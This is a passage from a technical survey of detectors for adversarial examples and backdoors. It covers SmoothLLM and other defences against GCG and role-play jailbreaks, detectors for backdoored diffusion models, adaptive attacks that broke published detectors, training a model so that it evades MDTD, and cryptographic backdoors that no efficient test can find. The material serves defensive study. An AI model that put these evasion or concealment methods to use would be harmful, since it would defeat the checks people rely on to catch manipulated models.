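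STAR's fixed threshold is a practical weakness. In one test on Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was 0.9997, but the F1 score at the standard threshold was only 0.61. STAR ranked the inputs almost perfectly, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A defender could correct the threshold with clean examples, but Park and colleagues designed STAR for defenders who have none.

STAR also compares the model's behaviour before and after a change, but it deletes the whole prompt and examines the same output both times. Malicious reasoning stands out because it becomes so improbable without the prompt. This is closer to the fragility of an adversarial example than to the stability of a backdoored image. Park and colleagues expect the method to also work on backdoors planted in training, but they haven't tested this.

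### Voting over altered prompts

The closest thing to an adversarial example for a chatbot is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. One attack, GCG, uses gradients to find a string of near-nonsense characters and adds it to the end of the request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that these strings are fragile. On Vicuna and Llama 2, randomly changing 10% of the characters in the string could cut the attack success rate below 1%.

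SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters throughout each one, and has the model answer them. A separate check classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer if most are harmful, and a harmless one otherwise. This applies the region-based vote to text. A defender could also flag prompts whose copies get conflicting answers.

The theory behind SmoothLLM uses a discrete version of the margin. Robey and colleagues call a jailbreak string $k$-unstable if it fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. Suppose $k=5$ and the string makes up 40 of the prompt's 100 characters. If every edit really changes a character, 10 random edits have a 36% chance of hitting the string at least five times, and 20 edits have a 97% chance. With five copies, the vote then blocks the jailbreak about 25% of the time with 10 edits and more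 than 99.9% of the time with 20. Voting helps only if the noise breaks the jailbreak in more than half the copies.

$k$-instability is a much stronger condition than a small margin. If a jailbreak has a margin of five characters, some change of that size breaks it, whereas $k$-instability requires every such change to break it. Taken literally, the condition is false whenever a very different string of the same length would also work. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces it with a probability based on how fragile the strings are in practice.

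Changing characters also makes ordinary requests harder to read, so safety comes at the expense of normal performance. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and instead uses rewrites that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) provides a general analysis for judging any defence of this kind, and its own defence can protect models whose weights are private.

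Many jailbreaks don't depend on exact wording. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences, including SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing, on open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were fluent requests that used role-play, hypothetical scenarios or several turns of conversation. They survive paraphrasing and character changes because the attack depends on their meaning, and random character changes sometimes increased the attack success rate. The boundary picture therefore carries over well to attacks that search for a precise string, but not to those that rely on the meaning of ordinary language.

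### Following an image as it forms

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, a network guided by the prompt predicts the noise that remains. These models don't sort inputs into classes, and *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that defences built on decision boundaries are hard to transfer to them.

One earlier detector, UFID, is similar to STRIP, but it compares images instead of checking whether a label stays the same. It creates several altered versions of a prompt, generates an image from each and measures how similar the images are. This requires generating several images for every prompt. More recent detectors examine the internal process that produces a single image.

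Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, took the idea for their detector, SET, from SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, but multiply neither pixels nor stored parameters. They multiply the cross-attention scores, which determine how much each part of the image draws on each word in the prompt. If $S$ contains these scores and $V$ contains the information from the words, the response is

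$$R^\lambda=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

If two words have scores of 2 and 1, the normal setting of $\lambda=1$ gives them weights of 73% and 27%. Doubling the scores ($\lambda=2$) gives 88% and 12%, and halving them ($\lambda=0.5$) gives 62% and 38%. SET measures how far the response moves from normal at several values of $\lambda$, in different layers and at different steps.

Clean prompts usually produce small, smooth shifts, and backdoored prompts produce larger, less regular ones. SCALE-UP relies on the opposite pattern, in which the backdoored input is the stable one. The direction of the difference can also vary between attacks, so SET learns the normal range from a small set of clean prompts and flags anything outside it. Its AUROC was on average 9.1% higher than the best earlier detector's, and its accuracy was 6.5% higher. The gains were largest for triggers that read like natural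 sentences.

The detector in *Backdoor Sentinel* doesn't perturb anything. If $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the noise that the network predicts at step $t$, it calculates the mean squared difference between neighbouring steps:

$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

This number stays stable for clean prompts but rises sharply at certain steps when the prompt contains a trigger, apparently because the backdoor changes how the image would normally develop. The defender uses 500 clean samples to set the limits for each step, and needs access to the model's noise predictions but not its weights. Wang and colleagues report that detection accuracy improved by an average of 11% across five attacks.

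However, the trigger may not detectably change the predicted noise. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu et al., September 2026) proposes tracking attention, the partly formed image and the predicted noise together. Its method, NDDL, trains a small model on clean prompts to predict how these measurements will change from one step to the next, and flags prompts for which the predictions are poor.

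Suppose the predictor's error on normal changes is at most $\eta$, and the backdoor adds an extra shift of size $\|\delta\|$. The error is then at most $\eta$ for a clean prompt and at least $\|\delta\|-\eta$ for a backdoored one, so the error always separates the two if $\|\delta\|>2\eta$. This holds only if the predictor stays accurate on unusual states that it never saw in training. The error measures distance from normal behaviour, not how close the prompt is to producing a different image.

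NDDL does perturb the prompt after it has raised an alarm, to find the trigger. It replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning and checks how far the score falls. A large fall marks the original word as part of the trigger. This search relies on the backdoor being fragile, because removing the right word should make the model generate the image normally again.

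## How far can these detectors be trusted against an informed attacker?

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks designed without considering the detector. An informed attacker tries to change the label while keeping the input's score within the range of clean inputs. Researchers have tested detectors against such attackers since 2017, and the attackers have usually evaded them.

### Ten failures in 2017 and thirteen in 2020

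In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors of adversarial examples. Six did much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. All ten failed against a fully informed attacker. Five gave no protection, three forced the attacker to change the image slightly more, and two had a larger effect, but only on simple datasets.

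The table shows the average $L_2$ change that the informed attacker needed on MNIST.

| Detector | Change needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | 2.31 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 |
| Density score | 3.81 |

Changes of 3.7 or 3.8 are large enough that people start to notice them. On CIFAR-10, dropout uncertainty forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but these were still only 1.1, which is invisible. The density score didn't work on CIFAR-10 even against the unaware attacker. About 80% of the C&W examples had a higher density than the clean images they came from. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten methods that they had not completely broken.

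The dropout test also shows how a weak evaluation can make a detector look more robust than it is. The first informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A better-designed attack then defeated it almost completely. Keeping the detector's details secret didn't help much, since adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy fooled the MNIST detector 90% of the time.

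Carlini and Wagner recommend that future evaluations use strong iterative attacks instead of relying on FGSM or JSMA, and show that a fully informed attacker fails. They also ask researchers to report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, test on more than MNIST, and publish their code. Seven of the ten detectors had no published code.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an adaptive attack must come after the defence is completely specified. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker gets another turn. The paper also recommends counting the best attack for each image. If two attacks each fool a detector on a different 50 of 100 images, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on all 100. Despite this advice, other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing defences, according to *On Evaluating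 Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019).

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some kind of adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading conferences and included both detectors and classifiers. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen, so passing a standard set of attacks doesn't show that a detector is safe.

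The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues was one of the thirteen. It measures how much ground the predicted class $y$ loses to another class $z$ when noise is added to the image. Tramèr and colleagues split this shift into two parts:

$$\mathbf{E}_\eta\big[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big]+\big[f_y(x)-f_z(x)\big]$$

The first part compares the two classes under noise, and the second is the predicted class's lead without noise. C&W examples look suspicious on the first part because they sit close to the decision boundary. PGD examples look suspicious on the second because PGD keeps perturbing the input after the label has changed, which makes the lead abnormally large.

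For example, if noise cuts a clean image's lead from 6 to 5.5, the shift is 0.5. If it cuts a PGD example's lead from 20 to 12, the shift is 8, and the test flags the image. But an adversarial example's lead can also fall from 6 to 5.5, and the test can't distinguish that example from the clean image.

Roth and colleagues claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255. When Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial examples that the model classified with ordinary confidence, the rate fell to 17% with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also gave the examples ordinary stability under noise, the test caught none of them, so it flagged clean images more often than malicious ones. Roth and colleagues had tried their own informed attack, but it only made the examples withstand noise and left the model overconfident in them.

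The combined test of Yu, Hu and colleagues also failed against an attack built specifically for it. The test rejects images that noise disturbs too much and images that are too hard to attack. It has to accept images between these extremes because most clean images fall there, but an adversarial example can fall there too.

### Attackers can choose the margin

Adversarial examples usually lie near the decision boundary only because many attacks minimise the change to the image, so an attacker who accepts a larger change can move them farther from the boundary.

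Zhao and colleagues ran the C&W attack on 100 images from each dataset, raising its confidence parameter, $\kappa$, and counted the BIM steps needed to change each image's label again.

| $\kappa$ | MNIST attack cost | MNIST $L_2$ change | CIFAR-10 attack cost | CIFAR-10 $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 1.91 | 8.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 2.11 | 17.3 | 0.67 |
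| 6 | 31.3 | 2.32 | 24.5 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 42.6 | 2.53 | 34.4 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack cost rose 25-fold while the change to the image grew only 2.4-fold. The attacker did even better on MNIST, where a 48% larger change raised the attack cost 42-fold. CLEVER scores also rose, which suggests that the examples were indeed farther from the decision boundary.

Zhao and colleagues accept that such examples could get past their detector, but they argue that a second defence can catch the larger changes. On MNIST, they added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images, and flagged any image it reproduced badly. The BIM detector alone caught every example up to $\kappa=15$ and missed about 3% at $\kappa=20$, while the detector and autoencoder together caught every example.

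That result is weaker than it looks, because the attack stopped well short of the limit Zhao and colleagues had set. At $\kappa=20$, the change was roughly 3.5, about twice as large as at $\kappa=0$, but the limit was 8.4. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points out that an $L_2$ change of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. Within a limit of 8.4, an attacker could probably turn many digits into genuine images of a different digit. A usable detector has to let most genuine images pass, so the worst-case attack success rate can't be zero.

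The CIFAR-10 experiment is more persuasive. Zhao and colleagues used an adversarially trained network and limited the $L_2$ change to 1.6. Without the detector, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at $\kappa=0$, 21% at $\kappa=10$ and never at $\kappa=15$ or above. The detector caught all the examples at $\kappa=0$, and the attack's success rate against the network and detector together never exceeded 3%.

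This combination makes geometric sense because adversarial training moves the boundary farther from clean images, which leaves the attacker less room to move past it. For example, if the clean image's margin is 1 and the limit on the change is 1.6, the adversarial example's margin is at most 0.6. Tramèr and colleagues likewise expected their attack on the log-odds test to work less well on an adversarially trained network, and left open whether a better attack exists.

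Zhao and colleagues tested only one kind of adaptive attack, which raises the network's confidence and so indirectly changes the number of steps needed to attack the input. They considered it infeasible to target the step count directly because it has no gradient to follow. However, missing gradients have been poor protection in the past. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had deliberately made its gradients useless. Its inventors claimed 50% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training, but the true figure was 0.16%, far worse than adversarial training alone. Zhao and colleagues' detector leaves the network unchanged, so it can't weaken adversarial training in this way, but its step count may be no harder to manipulate than that defence was to break.

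Zhao and colleagues ran no adaptive tests on backdoored inputs. They argue that their results for adversarial examples show how hard it is to bypass their method. But their backdoor detector uses a different score from the one used for adversarial examples, and an attacker who plants a backdoor can manipulate that score through the model's weights.

Attacks that target the detector's score still work well in recent tests. In 2026, they reduced the performance of Stoica and colleagues' detector of unfamiliar images to near chance, even at the recommended noise level.

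### When the attacker trains the model

An attacker who plants a backdoor can influence how stable both clean and backdoored inputs are under perturbation. Rajabi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this against MDTD, which flags inputs unusually far from the decision boundary. The attacker can train the model to be more robust on clean images, so that their distance from the boundary is closer to that of backdoored images. The attacker can also train the model to respond less strongly to the trigger, so that backdoored images lie nearer the boundary, like clean ones.

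The table shows MDTD's $F_1$ score, in Rajabi and colleagues' version, on CIFAR-10 when it used BIM to estimate distance.

| Trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Mild robust training | Strong robust training (accuracy) | Weaker trigger training (attack success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets white square | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.53 (36%) | 0.16 (71%) |
| Blended | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.42 (40%) | 0.80 (75%) |
| Coffee mug | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 (40%) | 0.88 (81%) |
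| Multicoloured square | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 (34%) | 0.89 (78%) |
| Watermark | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.68 (27%) | 0.93 (78%) |
| Invisible $L_2$ trigger | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.58 (35%) | 0.69 (85%) |

Rajabi and colleagues conclude that evading MDTD makes either the model or the backdoor work too poorly to be useful. This conclusion is fair for strong robust training, which cut accuracy on clean images from about 81% to 40% or less. A user would notice that drop and reject the model.

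The other results are less reassuring. Mild robust training lowered the score for Blended from 0.91 to 0.74, while accuracy fell by only about one percentage point and the trigger still worked 99.9% of the time. The strong setting used perturbations ten times as large. Rajabi and colleagues report no settings in between, where an attacker might find a better compromise.

With weaker trigger training, the BadNets score fell to 0.16. If the false positive rate stayed near its usual level, MDTD caught only about 9% of the backdoored images, compared with 71% before. The trigger also worked less often, on 71% of images instead of 97%. But if the detector's misses don't depend on whether the trigger works, the share of triggered images that both fool the model and pass the detector rises from about 28% to 65%. Rajabi and colleagues don't discuss this result, and describe the attack as impractical.

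The MDTD paper also argues that a user can recalibrate the detector by running clean images through the altered model. This should help against robust training, because the score fell partly because the threshold was outdated. But the paper's evidence for recalibration comes from its earlier tests on ordinary backdoored models.

An attacker who can only supply training data can also choose carefully which images to poison. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) found that randomly chosen images tend to lie near the centre of their own class in the network's internal features. After poisoning with BadNets or Blended triggers, these images form a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class. The closer an image was to the centre of its own class before poisoning, the farther it tended to end up from the target class.

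Their attack instead poisons images that an ordinary model already finds hard to tell from the target class. These images lie near the boundary, so the model needs to change less to accept the attacker's label, and the poisoned images blend in better with the target class. He and colleagues analyse a simplified model with two circular classes and a linear boundary. They judge how easily a defender could spot a poisoned image by its distance from the target class, relative to that class's spread.

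This most directly threatens detectors that look for unusual hidden-layer activity, such as activation clustering. It could also affect robustness scores, since a backdoor that barely moves the decision boundary may leave its inputs with smaller margins, but that needs a separate test. Attackers can also adapt the trigger to the detector, as Xie and colleagues showed with BaDExpert.

### What a strong detection claim implies

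The fact that earlier detectors were broken doesn't prove that a new one will fail, but Tramèr offers a way to judge a new detector's claim before anyone has found an attack. He proves that any detector reliable for every change of size up to $\epsilon$ could be turned into a classifier that gives the correct label for every change of size up to $\epsilon/2$.

Here the detector either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy within distance $\epsilon$. To classify an image $\hat x$ that an attacker may have changed by up to $\epsilon/2$, the new classifier follows these steps:

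1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

The search in the second step always succeeds if the detector is robust on $x$, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$ first, but this does no harm. By the triangle inequality,

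$$\|x'-x\|\le\|x'-\hat x\|+\|\hat x-x\|\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within the range where every image the detector accepts has the correct label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search is far too slow to run on a real network, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than computing power does. If a detection claim implies a robust classifier much better than any researchers have built, the most likely explanation is that the detector was tested against too weak an attack.

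To apply this test, add up the ways the detector can go wrong. A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues mislabelled 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, wrongly flagged at most 20%, and missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an $L_2$ size of up to 4. Its robust accuracy would then be at least

$$100\%-5\%-20\%-19\%=56\%$$

This implies a classifier with 56% accuracy against changes of up to 2, whereas the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Raghuram and colleagues had tested an adaptive attack, but it was probably far from the strongest possible.

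Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, including four that appeared earlier.

| Detector | Dataset and size of change | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $L_2$ 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
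| Yu, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 26/255 | At least 7% | 5% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best available at the time. The log-odds test was one of the two exceptions, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero. So an implausibly strong claim is a warning sign, but detectors with plausible claims can also fail.

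The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result. If the detector flagged 10% of clean images, the rate its threshold was set for, and the adversarially trained network mislabelled another 13%, then with an attack success rate of 3%, robust accuracy would be at least 74% for changes of up to 1.6. That implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 0.8. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 66% at 0.85. On these assumptions, the claim is ambitious but not absurd, and a stronger attack would probably lower the robust accuracy.

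Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust to changes of up to $\epsilon$, again through a slow search. Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this relationship. One classifier guarantees 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255, and a separately designed detector guarantees 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

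The theorem shows that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification at half the distance, not that it is impossible. It applies only when the measure of a change's size obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not. The theorem also has little bearing on backdoors, because a backdoor detector only has to recognise inputs with the trigger, while Tramèr's detector has to handle every possible change within a given distance.

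### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The strongest negative results for backdoors come from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one through a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. They study whether the bank can discover this by testing the model.

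One backdoor construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the backdoor activates, and otherwise the model behaves normally. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

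The defender therefore cannot find the backdoor by querying the model, however many inputs they attack or add noise to. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from people who can read the weights. It applies to small networks in which the first layer has random weights and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly, on the correct data, and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting weights from random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

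No efficient whole-model score can detect the backdoor in these models, whether it measures robustness or anything else. The same reasoning limits efforts to certify resistance to adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust models. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that method could produce a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust model.

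Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent. This would defeat detectors such as BaDExpert that depend on briefly retraining the model, although a defender would probably become suspicious if training had no effect.

These results don't show that ordinary poisoned networks are undetectable. The backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read the weights were constructed for one-layer networks with random features, and it is an open question whether they would survive further training. The theorems also concern a defender who has to find the backdoor without seeing an input that uses it, whereas a detector that checks each incoming input can examine such an input when it arrives.

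Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence for this situation, which is to average the model's output over random points in a region around the input. If two inputs are much closer together than the region's size $\sigma$, their averages are nearly the same, so a trigger that makes only a small change can't have much effect. This holds for any model, even one designed maliciously. The averaged model also stays accurate if the true labels and the distribution of inputs vary smoothly enough.

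The defender has to choose $\sigma$, and a larger value reduces accuracy more. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a trigger that makes a bigger change. With the signature construction, the attacker can also decide whether backdoored inputs are fragile or stable, which undermines any detector that expects one or the other. In the basic form, a small change to the signature makes it invalid, so the backdoored input is extremely fragile. By adding an error-correcting code, the attacker can make the backdoor withstand changes up to a chosen size.

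### When a trigger can be recognised

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees both the model and a suspicious input. They describe the problem as a game for classifiers with two possible outputs:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$ from a known class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
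3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

These detectors depend on the assumption that the attacker can't choose the trigger. If the attacker could choose $f$ and $f^*$ after learning the trigger, they could start with a function that already had an exception at that input and insert the backdoor by moving the exception elsewhere. The defender would then have no way to tell the original function from the backdoored one and could only guess.

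With unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of labels. The defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\epsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be nearly certain of winning if $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

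In the winning strategy, the defender leaves the input unchanged, draws a small random sample of other inputs, labels them with the suspicious model, and learns a new function from them. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs on which the backdoor changed the answer, so the new function predicts what the model would output for the suspicious input without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with many samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the suspicious model's output.

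Suppose the backdoor changes one input in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. The proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, and each sample has at most a 20% chance of including a changed input. With enough repetitions, the defender fails at most about 1.5% of the time. If the VC dimension were 100,000, the bound on the failure rate would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. Large neural networks can have very high VC dimensions, so the guarantee would apply to them only if the backdoor changed an extremely small share of inputs.

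The defender also has to finish in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, but that none exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker can use it to hide an exception for one input so well that the defender does barely better than chance, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

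This result applies to every efficient robustness score, so none can recognise triggers in every possible model. The theorem does not rule out a detector that works well on ordinarily trained networks, which may be much easier to defend than deliberately obfuscated circuits. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient detection is possible for circuits with few layers.

Their trigger is also a single input drawn from the usual distribution, so it doesn't look unusual, while the triggers in most experiments, such as a sticker or a Blended pattern, add something that clean images lack. That makes the defender's task harder in the game than in practice. But real attackers choose their own triggers, and the positive results don't cover that case.

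Decision trees classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long chain of questions to single them out, so the test that Christiano and colleagues found flags any input that ends up unusually deep in the tree. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one in a million uniformly random inputs get as far as 30 questions. The test takes no longer than classifying the input once, and it examines how the tree reached its answer instead of perturbing the input.
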